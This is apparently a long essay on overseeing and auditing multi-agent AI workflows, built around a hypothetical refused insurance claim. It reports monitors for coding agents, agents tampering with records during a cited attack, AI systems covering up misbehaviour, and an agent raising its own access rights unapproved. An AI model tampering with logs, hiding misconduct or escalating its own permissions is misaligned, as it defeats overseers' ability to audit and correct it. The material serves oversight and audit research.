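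For the insurer, the main drawback of a better handoff would be extra reading time, since an invoice takes longer to read than a status code. A badly chosen form can also obscure the information a reviewer needs. IMDA suggests including a confidence score in an approval request, but a reviewer who saw 0.81 beside Hallam's exclusion might trust the exclusion more. The form should label the score as the model's own estimate, or omit it unless the insurer has compared such scores with actual results.

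### Writing a decision brief before the agents act

The reviewer still needs a summary short enough to use. A decision brief states the decision, the main reason for it, the best alternative the workflow rejected, and what would change the result. The brief for Hallam's claim might look like this.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the choice? | Refuse the claim for £9,400. |
| What is the main reason? | The corroded joint suggests a slow leak, which clause 4.2 excludes, and the fraud score of 0.62 is above 0.6. |
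| What was the best alternative? | Ask the plumber how quickly the joint failed. The workflow has no step for this. |
| What would change the result? | Evidence that the joint gave way suddenly, or a fraud score of 0.6 or less. |

The reviewer would know from the last answer to check whether the invoice mentions how fast the joint failed, and she would find the word "overnight". The third answer reveals a fault in the workflow's design, which the owner can fix.

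IMDA similarly advises firms to keep approval requests short and clear instead of showing people long logs. For high-risk actions, it suggests that reviewers write a justification before approving or rejecting the request. The four-part brief is an untested proposal.

Research on surgical checklists suggests that a short form can help but does not always do so. In 2009, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent in eight hospitals that introduced a World Health Organization checklist. But a study of 101 Ontario hospitals that adopted checklists found no significant fall in deaths. Researchers disagree about why, but one plausible explanation is that some teams completed the form without having the conversations it was meant to prompt.

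A brief could easily become a formality, especially if an agent writes all of it, and the agent's answers may not reflect how it made the decision. For important cases, software should therefore rerun the claim with the relevant fact changed to check whether the decision changes. The reviewer should also write the main reason in her own words. At five minutes a brief, 600 refusals a day would occupy about six full-time staff, so the insurer would probably want full briefs only for the cases it has classed as serious.

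### Asking the named person to explain a case unaided

A signed brief does not prove that the signer understood it, and asking her whether she did is not much better. In experiments published in 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out how the devices worked.

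An unaided-explanation test checks whether the owner can explain decisions she has approved without consulting the trace or an AI assistant. Perhaps once a month, someone picks recent cases at random from those she has approved. She reviews each one as she normally would, puts the file away and explains the decision to a colleague who has the trace open. The colleague asks what evidence the decision relied on, what would have changed it and where someone could have stepped in.

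Here is an answer that fails:

> "The policy agent found that clause 4.2 probably applied because the joint was corroded. The fraud agent gave a score of 0.62, which is above the threshold. The system refuses when it gets both results."

Everything in this answer is true, but when the colleague asks how quickly the joint failed, the owner says that the policy agent would have taken that into account. She has learned what is in the record but doesn't understand the decision, and could not answer Hallam's obvious objection.

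This one passes:

> "We refused the claim because there were two weak signs against it. If there had been only one, we would have paid. The policy agent classed the damage as a slow leak, but it was given only the words 'corroded joint'. The plumber wrote that the joint gave way overnight. I suspect the wrong date on her form raised the fraud score, but we'd have to rerun the claim to know. I don't think we can defend the refusal, and I want to reopen the claim."

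The second answer passes, even though the owner concludes that the decision was wrong, because she can say what happened, where the reasoning failed and what she does not know.

The closest official equivalent comes from Reid and colleagues, who advise organisations to sample completed workflows, ask reviewers to reconstruct what happened and why, and measure accuracy, time taken, missed handoffs and the reviewers' confidence. They do not require reviewers to work without the record, and they cite no trial of the method. The doctors in Starmer's study repeated information back straight after hearing it, which is easier than reconstructing a workflow.

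Twenty half-hour sessions with two people would take 20 working hours. If the owner passed 16 of them, her true pass rate could plausibly be between 56 and 94 per cent, so the test can reveal a serious problem but cannot rank good reviewers. The colleague can check her answers only against the trace, so if the policy agent's rationale was false, both may agree on the wrong reason. If managers use the test to punish people, owners will rehearse stock answers or try to influence which cases come up. The insurer should first treat a failure as a possible fault in the brief, the workload or the workflow.

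### Limiting volume and complexity

An owner who could pass the test with five cases a day may fail it with fifty. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and level of risk. When the queue exceeds that maximum, the organisation has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

American laboratories already work under a limit of this kind. Newspapers reported in the 1980s that overworked technicians were missing signs of cancer in cervical smears. Congress passed a law in 1988 that led to a maximum of 100 slides a day for each person who examines them by microscope. Within that maximum, a supervisor must set a limit for each technician based on that person's performance and reassess it every six months.

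To set a sensible limit, the insurer has to know when its reviewers start missing errors. IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers overrule agents, since a low rate may mean that they approve everything, though it may also mean that the agents are usually right. Reid and colleagues propose a more direct measure, inserting known errors into the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports do this by adding false images of weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

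Planted errors may also help people stay alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched images for tools. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Claims reviewers, who rarely see a wrong decision, are closer to the second condition. However, every planted error takes review time, and the insurer must make sure that none reaches a customer.

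Simplifying the workflow can save more time than adding reviewers. Software teams have long kept changes small so that colleagues can follow them. Google's engineers reported in 2018 that the median change there altered 24 lines of code. In conversations with Australian businesses, Reid and colleagues found that some tightly controlled customer-facing systems pass the full original material to the next agent and often have only one agent active at a time. The businesses accept less flexible agents in return. If Hallam's insurer had passed on the full original material, the policy agent would have received the word "overnight".

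A cap fails under commercial pressure. After a hard frost, the insurer might receive five times its usual number of claims for burst pipes, and customers would rather have a quick answer than one that a reviewer has understood. The insurer could let agents pay the straightforward claims and make only the refusals wait for a reviewer. Managers should have to record any decision to raise the cap, so that a reviewer is not blamed for their choice.

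### Letting a challenge change the rule

Some mistakes will get through, and the people they affect are often the first to know. Most complaints procedures can correct a single decision, but that is not enough when an agent applies the same reasoning to thousands of people.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used simple automated arithmetic, is an example of the problem. From 2015, the government spread welfare recipients' annual income evenly across the year and demanded money back when the average did not match what they had reported each fortnight. From 2017, members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that averages alone could not prove a debt. The government neither appealed against those rulings nor abandoned the method. People who appealed could win, but others kept receiving demands until November 2019. By then the government had wrongly claimed at least A$1.7 billion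 from about 433,000 people.

Aviation authorities sometimes order a repair when a fault is only suspected. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, investigators suspected that ice had blocked its speed sensors. Within three months, the European regulator ordered airlines to replace that type of sensor on other aircraft of the same family.

At the insurer, the person who handles Hallam's complaint should be able to see the original invoice and send the case to the workflow's owner. The owner should be able to suspend the step that shortens invoices and search for other refusals that depended on it, which could find customers who never complained. Paying them would be expensive, so the manager whose budget would cover the payments should not decide whether to search.

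A single complaint can also lead to a bad rule. If the insurer stopped treating corrosion as a sign of a slow leak, it would pay some claims that the policy excludes. Before making that change, it should run the new workflow on old claims to see which results would change. Robodebt shows how much harm can follow when nobody connects complaints to the rule behind them, but it does not show which complaints procedure works best.

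### How AI companies oversee their own agents

Companies that develop AI models have to decide what their staff will look at. OpenAI relies heavily on an automated monitor for its internal coding agents. According to IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, the monitor reads the agents' full conversation history, including their chains of thought and the results of tool calls, and sends human reviewers only the interactions that seem problematic. OpenAI says less than 0.1 per cent of the traffic goes unmonitored. In one case, the company found its own instructions had encouraged an agent's unwanted behaviour. It rewrote them, which made similar incidents rarer but did not end them.

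This arrangement directs human attention to suspected misconduct, and the revised instructions are an example of a rule being changed because of an incident. But the arrangement does not help anyone understand the work that the monitor lets through. A similar monitor at the insurer would probably not have flagged Hallam's refusal, because no agent did anything suspicious.

The Chinese technology company Tencent described to IMDA how its engineers use its coding agent, CodeBuddy. The agent can read files freely but needs permission to change them, which lasts for one session. Permission to run a type of command can last for a whole project. When the agent proposes a complex command, it explains the command and any side effects in plain language. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, the software can ask again. Tencent designed these settings to avoid tiring people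 with requests. However, an engineer may approve a type of command once and never look at the later ones. The case study does not measure how well engineers understand what they approve.

### The moral crumple zone

A company could adopt some of these practices and end up mainly with somebody to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this problem after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it. An organisation can create such a position deliberately or by accident.

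One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct reading of some of the water levels they needed, and the indirect reading was wrong. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but managers had ignored weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a misleading control room.

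The concept does not excuse every operator. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver could have prevented the death, but American investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and she later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The investigators also found that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had done too little about people's known tendency to stop paying attention when monitoring automation. Prosecutors did not charge the company.

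If an organisation only names an owner for an agentic workflow, it creates a moral crumple zone, in which she takes the blame for decisions she had little control over. The best protection is real authority to stop the agents, with a limit on the volume of their work so that she has time to use it. She also needs the original evidence, so that she does not have to infer the state of a claim from a status code, as the operators at Three Mile Island had to infer the reactor's water level. Letting people challenge the rule behind a decision also helps, because it directs attention to those who designed the workflow.

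Decision briefs and explanation tests can help or harm the reviewer. Her signature on a brief makes her easy to blame, and her employer could use a failed test as evidence that she was careless. The insurer can reduce that risk by recording what she received, how long she had and what she could change. If Hallam takes the refusal to an ombudsman and the file shows that the reviewer had only 30 seconds and a status code, the manager who set that workload will have more to explain than the reviewer.

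## What an audit of an agentic workflow needs

An ombudsman who opened that file would still be relying on the insurer's own account of the refusal. An auditor must be able to check such an account without trusting the people who wrote it. This requires auditability, which means an outsider can establish from trustworthy evidence what the system did, under whose authority, and whether that was allowed. An audit of Ruth Hallam's claim would also have to establish why the agents refused it and whether anyone at the insurer understood the refusal.

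| Question | Evidence | Test |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A complete trace that nobody can secretly change | Compare the trace with outside records, such as bank payments and the original invoice |
| Who authorised it? | The permission granted at each handoff | Follow an action back to a person and check every link |
| Why did it happen? | The inputs, instructions and model versions used at the time | Rerun the case with one contribution changed |
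| Did any person understand it? | Interviews with the people said to be accountable | Ask them to state the reason, defend it and show how they could revise it |

### What the record has to contain

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what must be true of a system before an audit can reach a defensible verdict. They write the verdict as a list of five items:

verdict = (action, context, compliance, responsibility, integrity)

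Each item depends on a different property of the record, and they call these properties the five dimensions of auditability. The table's examples of gaps come from Hallam's insurer.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | What to measure | A possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions recorded, and share of the necessary details kept for each | The log shows a contract search but not the text it returned |
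| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of the run's phases that the record covers | An earlier attempt to pay, which a control blocked, is missing |
| Policy checkability | Did it follow the rules? | Share of rules that the record can settle | The log has no field for a person's approval |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility | The log names the payment agent but not who gave it the power to refuse |
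| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | Strength of the protection against changes | An administrator can edit old entries |

The gap in policy checkability is easy to overlook. Suppose the insurer requires a person to approve every refusal above £5,000. If the log has no field for approvals, an auditor who reads all sixty entries still cannot tell whether the insurer followed the rule. Nian and colleagues call such a rule undecidable from the record, and prove that one missing field can make a rule undecidable however many events the log holds. The insurer should therefore list its rules before it designs the log.

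They also propose an Auditability Card, a short disclosure to accompany any agent system. Its first five questions are which actions the system records, which phases it covers, which rules an auditor can check, how far back responsibility goes and what protects the record. The sixth is what happens if logs are missing. Their sample card describes Aegis, their program that checks each tool call before it runs. According to the card, Aegis records only part of the chain of delegation and cannot recover missing logs.

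Measurements of Aegis suggest that better records can be kept with little delay. It typically added 8.3 milliseconds to a tool call, while a language model may take seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly stopped 1.2 per cent of 500 harmless calls. A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. These findings are only indirect evidence about auditability, because a project can have a security fault and still keep good records.

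The team also tested a method for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text when the logs are gone. It hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words. In tests with four to six agents, it correctly attributed 82 to 87 per cent of the word fragments. With every agent identifier removed, its agent-level attribution was only 22 to 24 per cent, though the comparison methods reached at most 4 per cent. An insurer should keep its logs rather than rely on such a method.

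All three sets of measurements come from Nian and colleagues' own tools, and the team has not yet carried out a complete audit of one working system. They also give no guidance on what score on each dimension is good enough, so an organisation must decide that for itself.

### Protecting the log from later changes

An insurer facing a complaint has a motive to alter its records. Software can make such changes detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a piece of text. Changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so an altered entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next.

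Suppose someone at the insurer changes "corroded joint" to "slow leak" in entry 12 of Hallam's trace. The fingerprint of entry 12 would no longer match the copy in entry 13. The person could recalculate every fingerprint from there to entry 60, and the chain would look sound again. But the final fingerprint would have changed, so an auditor or regulator who had received the original fingerprint on the day of the refusal would notice. If the insurer holds the only copies of the trace and its fingerprints, the chain offers little protection against tampering by the insurer.

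Nian and colleagues rank protection on four levels. At level 0, people can change entries without detection. At level 1, the software allows additions but no deletions or reordering. Level 2 adds the chain of hashes, and level 3 adds digital signatures, which let an outsider check who signed an entry without relying on the system that produced it. Only two of the earlier approaches they reviewed offered any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection.

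None of these levels guarantees that an entry is true. If an agent writes a false rationale, the chain preserves it, and an unlogged event does not break the chain. Agents can also interfere with records before the software seals them, as some did during the Hugging Face attack. METR argued in a post on 6 October 2026 that companies should treat their tools for observing agents as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. At a minimum, an agent should not be able to write to the store that holds its own trace.

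### Tracing authority back to a person

A genuine record of a refusal does not prove that anyone authorised the refusal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a hierarchy in which authority passes from a human user through the organisation operating the system, the orchestrator and the other agents to the tool that carries out the action. Each step should pass on no more authority than it received.

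For Hallam's claim, an auditor would start from the refusal in the payment system and work backwards. The payment agent should have had a permission, valid at 09:14 that morning, to refuse claims of this type and size. The orchestrator that gave it the permission should have held at least as much authority, and the chain of permissions should end with a named manager who approved the workflow for such refusals. If her approval covered only payments, the refusal was unauthorised even though every login was valid.

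Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for when a call passes identity checks but nobody can connect it to a task a person authorised. They consider these calls more dangerous than calls with no valid identity, because they look legitimate. ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, gives a hypothetical example in which an agent raises its own access rights for half an hour. The log contains the entry "Permission temporarily elevated to complete task", but no person approved the change.

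The review cites a survey in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor across all their environments. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, ran the survey in September and October 2025 and received 285 responses from IT and security professionals. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing identities, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire. In the same survey, 84 per cent of respondents doubted they could pass an audit of their agents' behaviour or access.

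Sources describe the 28 per cent figure differently. Strata refers to tracing an action to "a human sponsor", but the Cloud Security Alliance announcement uses "a human or system". Tracing an action to a system is easier and leaves open who was responsible. If the announcement's wording is closer to the original question, fewer than 28 per cent may be able to trace actions to a person. Some of the other 72 per cent may still have partial accountability, because the figure excludes companies that can trace actions in most but not all of their environments.

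Other surveys suggest that one cause of the gap is that agents often don't have their own accounts. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access* (2026) reports that 43 per cent of organisations run agents on shared or generic accounts, and 31 per cent let agents act under a human user's identity. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68 per cent cannot clearly tell agents' activity from humans'. If the insurer's payment agent used a claims handler's login, even a perfectly preserved log would name the handler as the person who refused Hallam.

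Digital signatures would help here, but Surapani and colleagues point out that a signature proves only that the holder of a key signed something. It can't prove that the manager who approved "settle burst-pipe claims" understood that the agents would refuse some of those claims because of corrosion. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot prove this understanding either.

### Replaying the decision

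Low scores in studies of failure attribution suggest that reading the trace is an unreliable way to find out why agents reached a decision. An experiment gives stronger evidence. The auditor restores the case with the same invoice, instructions, model versions and tool results, but disconnects the real payment system. She then reruns it, first unchanged and then with one agent's contribution altered.

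The auditor needs to run each version of the claim many times because the outputs vary. Suppose she replays Hallam's claim 100 times unchanged and the workflow refuses it 84 times. She then replaces "corroded joint" with "corroded joint gave way overnight", and the workflow refuses the claim 12 times in 100. The difference is 72 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 62 to 82, so the shortened invoice clearly made a large difference. If she had run each version only ten times and counted eight refusals and five, the interval would have been about −10 to 70 points, and she could not have ruled out chance.

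What the auditor learns also depends on which change she makes. If she deleted the evidence agent's message, the policy agent would have no description of the damage, and the result might show only that it needs one. To test the suspected mistake, she would restore the plumber's full sentence. To test the policy agent, she would keep the short message and replace the conclusion the agent drew from it.

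These experiments show what affected the outcome, including factors that no agent mentioned, but they cannot show that the outcome was justified. If a workflow refused claims from one postcode in every replay, the auditor would know the cause but would still have to decide whether the insurer may use postcodes to decide claims.

### When either of two agents would have been enough

Changing one contribution at a time works for Hallam's claim because the insurer's rule requires both a probable exclusion and a fraud score above 0.6 for a refusal. The insurer could instead have told the payment agent to refuse a claim if it found either one. For simplicity, the table assumes the agents give the same answers every time.

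| Replay | Result if refusal needs both signs | Result if either sign is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Refused | Refused |
| Exclusion removed | Paid | Refused |
| Fraud score lowered | Paid | Refused |
| Both changed | Paid | Paid |

Under the second rule, the exclusion and the fraud score are each enough to stop the payment, so removing the exclusion or lowering the score alone makes no difference. An auditor who changed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither agent caused the refusal. She has to change both in the same replay to see that they caused it together.

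The philosophical literature on causation offers a way to grade such cases, which Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned into a measure of responsibility in 2004. In the version that Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use, the measure is:

responsibility = 1 ÷ (number of contributions changed + number of other facts held fixed)

The auditor looks for the smallest change that would have reversed the outcome, sometimes while holding other facts as they were. If either sign is enough for a refusal, she has to change two contributions, so each agent's responsibility is ½. Under the insurer's actual rule, changing one is enough, so each agent's responsibility is 1. These numbers need not add up to 1 and are not shares of the compensation the insurer owes.

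The work of testing every combination grows quickly. With 8 contributions there are 256 combinations, and with 20 there are more than a million, even before repeating any tests to account for varying outputs. An auditor of a long workflow therefore needs a way to decide which contributions to test.

### What Audita adds

Audita is a prototype from Duke University that combines protected records with replay. Every agent signs each message, cites the earlier messages it acted on and states the effect the message should have. The software seals these messages in a record that several parties can check. After a failure, Audita first discards messages that did not affect the outcome, such as a second refusal that arrived after the insurer had closed the case. It then grades the remaining messages for responsibility and replays the case to confirm each supposed cause.

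Du and Chen report the result under four headings from the law of negligence: duty, breach, causation and harm. This lets an auditor distinguish a cause from a fault. Hallam's policy agent helped to cause the refusal, but it may have drawn a fair conclusion from the two words it received. The evidence agent breached a duty only if the insurer had told it to pass on how quickly the damage happened. In one of Du and Chen's tests, changing the list of duties but not the facts changed the verdict on who was culpable in 69.8 per cent of cases. The insurer therefore has to write down the duties before a dispute begins.

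The paper tested Audita on teams of language models that solved school maths problems, with some faults inserted deliberately. Each method's score was the total difference between the responsibility it assigned and the true figures, so lower was better. Audita scored 0.159, the best rival method 0.223, and a language model acting as judge 0.589. By the paper's definition, 138 of 145 failures with a single inserted fault had more than one responsible agent, but the judge could name only one. The true figures came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies, so the comparison partly measures how well each method fits that theory.

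In simulated robot accidents, Audita identified exactly the causes that had been planted. It blamed no agent in 300 accidents that had no culprit, while the language model judges named one every time, even though "none" was an option. Forged entries did not change its verdicts, but in an unsigned copy of the records they caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 trials. An attacker with a valid key could still arrange events so that an innocent agent actually contributed to the harm. Audita reported that agent as a cause in all 600 such cases, but never as culpable.

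These results all come from simulations and small test systems. Exact replay also requires fixed model weights and careful control of how the software runs, which an insurer that rents a commercial model will not have. It would have to rely on repeated runs and confidence intervals. Audita also can't detect influence outside the recorded channel. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off that channel, Audita's verdict omitted some of the responsibility but did not reassign it. Audita's advantage also depends on being able to run the case again. On old logs that nobody could replay, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, compared with 51.1 per cent for the best language model judge.

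### How much a sample can show

An auditor cannot investigate 10,000 decisions a day this way, so she takes a random sample. Suppose she examines 300 decisions and finds no failures. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the value of p for which:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

This gives a p of about 1 per cent. A clean sample of 300 is good evidence that the workflow fails in less than 5 per cent of cases, but a 1 per cent failure rate would still mean 100 bad decisions a day.

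The same arithmetic gives the chance of catching a known type of fault. If a fault affects 0.5 per cent of decisions, the chance that a sample of 300 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.995³⁰⁰, or about 78 per cent. The auditor would need 598 cases to raise that chance to 95 per cent. These figures also assume that she recognises every fault she sees. If she recognises only half of them, as she might when each refusal cites a real clause, the chance of catching the fault in 300 cases falls to about 53 per cent. At 27 minutes a case, reviewing 300 cases would already take 135 hours.

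Random samples are much worse at finding rare events in which agents act together. Suppose several of the insurer's agents share a memory, and a false note in it causes 50 wrong refusals within an hour, once in a year of 3.65 million decisions. A random sample of 300 of that year's decisions would have about a 0.4 per cent chance of including any of the 50. Even if it included one, that refusal would look ordinary, because the connection between the 50 cases would appear only when somebody compared them.

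For this kind of failure, the auditor needs to choose some cases at random and others by their connections. She can look for bursts of similar refusals, messages between agents that should be working separately, shared files, and changes to permissions. She can then pull every run linked to one that looks odd. This search will miss patterns she did not think to look for. She still needs the random sample, because only that sample can be used to estimate the overall failure rate.

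### Interviewing the people said to be accountable

By this stage an auditor could have a protected trace, a complete chain of authority and a tested cause, and still not know whether anyone at the insurer could explain the refusal. Nian and colleagues consider adding interpretability as a sixth dimension but decide that keeping enough detail about each action largely covers it. Hallam's case suggests that it doesn't, because nobody understood the decision despite a detailed record.

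In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, a report on a workshop of thirty experts, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) argue that an overseer needs the power to intervene, access to what she must understand, the authority to act and a procedure to follow. They write that audit trails are necessary for this but not sufficient. An auditor can check the procedure on paper but has to talk to the overseer to find out what she understands.

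Financial auditors already do something similar. American auditing standards describe a walkthrough, in which the auditor follows one transaction through a company's process and asks staff at the important points what they understand the procedure to require. Under the same standards, staff's answers are not sufficient evidence on their own, so auditors also examine documents and run tests.

An audit of agents could use the same combination. The auditor picks a decision, completes the first three tests and records her findings. She then asks the insurer who is accountable for the decision and interviews that person. The interview resembles the insurer's own unaided-explanation test, but an outsider chooses the case and has already replayed it, so the person could not pass by confidently repeating a false rationale. The auditor could score the person on the three abilities that are missing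 when a reason is socially absent.

| Ability | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the reason | Repeats the recorded rationale | Names the main cause but not where it came from | Explains in her own words the cause that the replay confirmed |
| Defend it | Cannot respond to the obvious objection | Knows what evidence would settle the objection | Answers it from the evidence, or concedes that the decision was wrong and explains why |
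| Revise it | Does not know how to change the result | Knows who can change it | Can reopen the case and get the rule behind it changed |

A zero on any row should mean a fail, because being able to explain a refusal does not make up for being unable to correct it. The manager who approved the insurer's workflow would probably score 2 for revising the decision and 0 for stating the reason. The insurer might let her bring in colleagues, as long as they can all answer within, say, one working day. The auditor would then score the group.

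Two auditors should score each interview separately. If they often disagree, the scale is too vague to compare companies. Articulate people may also get higher scores than they deserve. Nobody has tested this proposed method, but it would at least produce evidence about understanding.

### Auditing results or auditing reasons

All this work may seem excessive if the workflow makes good decisions. In a 2019 article on medical AI, the philosopher Alex John London made a strong case for judging by results. Aspirin and anaesthetics came into use before anyone understood how they worked, and scientists took about seventy years to discover aspirin's mechanism. How lithium steadies mood is still unclear. Plausible theories, on the other hand, have led doctors to give treatments that trials later showed to be useless or harmful. London argued that if careful tests have shown a system to be more accurate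 than the alternatives on a well-defined task, insisting on an explanation could lead to deaths.

The argument applies well to some agentic work. If an agent extracts the total from an invoice, an auditor can check 10,000 totals against the original invoices, and it would not matter much that nobody could explain how the model read them. Results are also harder to fake than reasons, because an agent may write a convincing rationale for a wrong total, but checking the invoice would still reveal the error.

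To audit results, however, the auditor needs to know which decisions were right. The insurer often won't know this for the claims it refuses, because a customer who accepts a wrong refusal gives it no sign of the mistake. A low rate of successful complaints might mean that the agents are accurate or that customers give up. The auditor would have to send someone to inspect the pipes for a random sample of refused claims, but by then a plumber may have thrown away the broken joint.

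Past results can also mislead. In the 1990s, American researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the hospital data, patients with asthma died less often because doctors treated them urgently and often sent them to intensive care. One model, whose rules people could read, therefore learned that asthma lowers the risk. A test against old records would have confirmed the rule, but a hospital that used it to send asthma patients home might have killed some of them. The researchers decided against using a more accurate neural network because it might have learned similar patterns that they could not see. A trial of the system in actual use would also have revealed the problem, as a defender of London could reply, but reading the rule was faster and safer for the patients.

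Evidence of reliability is weakest in three kinds of case. The first is a case unlike those in the test. A high score on last year's claims gives little assurance about a new type of pipe or a change in the contract. The second is a decision with no agreed right answer. How much suspicion justifies delaying an honest customer's payment is partly a question of values, and an accuracy score measures only agreement with the answer the testers chose. The third is a case that the person affected may have a right to contest, which an overall accuracy figure cannot settle.

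An auditor should test results wherever the right answer is available and use the findings to decide where to examine reasons. Good results may be enough for routine, reversible tasks, but when refusals do serious harm, she needs to examine the reasons as well. An insurer might be right on average while using a rule it could not defend to the people it affects.

### Independence and access

An audit's reliability also depends on who carries it out. An auditor the company chooses, pays and can dismiss has a reason to be lenient, and one who has to ask for each file can see only what the company thinks of giving her. An internal team knows the workflow better and costs less, so it is sensible to use one for monthly checks. But Hallam, or a regulator, has little reason to accept that team's findings in a dispute.

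In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, METR urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether agents deceived people or colluded, whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's planned remedy would deal with the cause.

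METR says investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Removing parts of that data and retraining the model would give stronger evidence. A full investigation could take weeks or months. METR has an interest in the proposal because it is a likely candidate for such work, but the Hugging Face investigators lacked several of these kinds of access and could not rerun the main model.

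It also matters who controls the audit report. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that the companies in METR's pilot assessment of internal AI agents had no right to approve the final version, whereas OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published account of the Hugging Face attack. Companies have legitimate secrets, so one compromise would be to let them propose cuts and have the auditor publicly describe what was cut and why.

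Hallam's insurer cannot offer all of this, because it rents the model and has no access to the training data. It can give the auditor its own traces and make its staff available. Its contract with the supplier should at least guarantee that the auditor can run the model version that was in use when the agents made the decision.

Full access also puts customers' privacy at risk, because the traces contain their bank details, photographs of their homes and sometimes medical information. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox, since the records that make agents accountable can become a form of surveillance. They suggest limiting each person's access by role and disclosing only the relevant parts of a record. For example, an auditor checking whether a manager authorised a refusal does not need the photographs of Hallam's kitchen.

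Two American state laws that took effect on 1 January 2026 require some of the disclosures an auditor would want. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in decisions such as hiring and promotion, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for those decisions. Neither law requires an employer or developer to let an independent auditor replay a decision or question the staff responsible for it. An Illinois applicant in April's position would learn that an AI system was used in the decision to reject her, but not whether the manager understood the system's advice.

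### Audits that become paperwork

Requiring audits does not guarantee useful ones. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power found that as auditing spread through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s, auditors often checked an organisation's systems of control rather than the quality of its work. Organisations responded by producing whatever records made them easy to audit. Power warned that such audits can become rituals that reassure people without finding out much.

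Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use automated tools to screen job candidates to get an independent audit each year and publish a summary. The audit must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, but it need not examine why any individual was rejected. A 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have been covered by the law, or may have decided for themselves that it did not apply to them, but the researchers could not tell which.

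The tests described here could go the same way. An insurer could fill in the Auditability Card once and never update it, replay only the cases it expects to pass, and coach one employee to give good interviews. A regulator could guard against this by occasionally testing the auditors on a copy of a workflow with a known fault. For example, the regulator might have one agent shorten an invoice before passing it on, as happened to Hallam's, and see which auditors notice what is missing.
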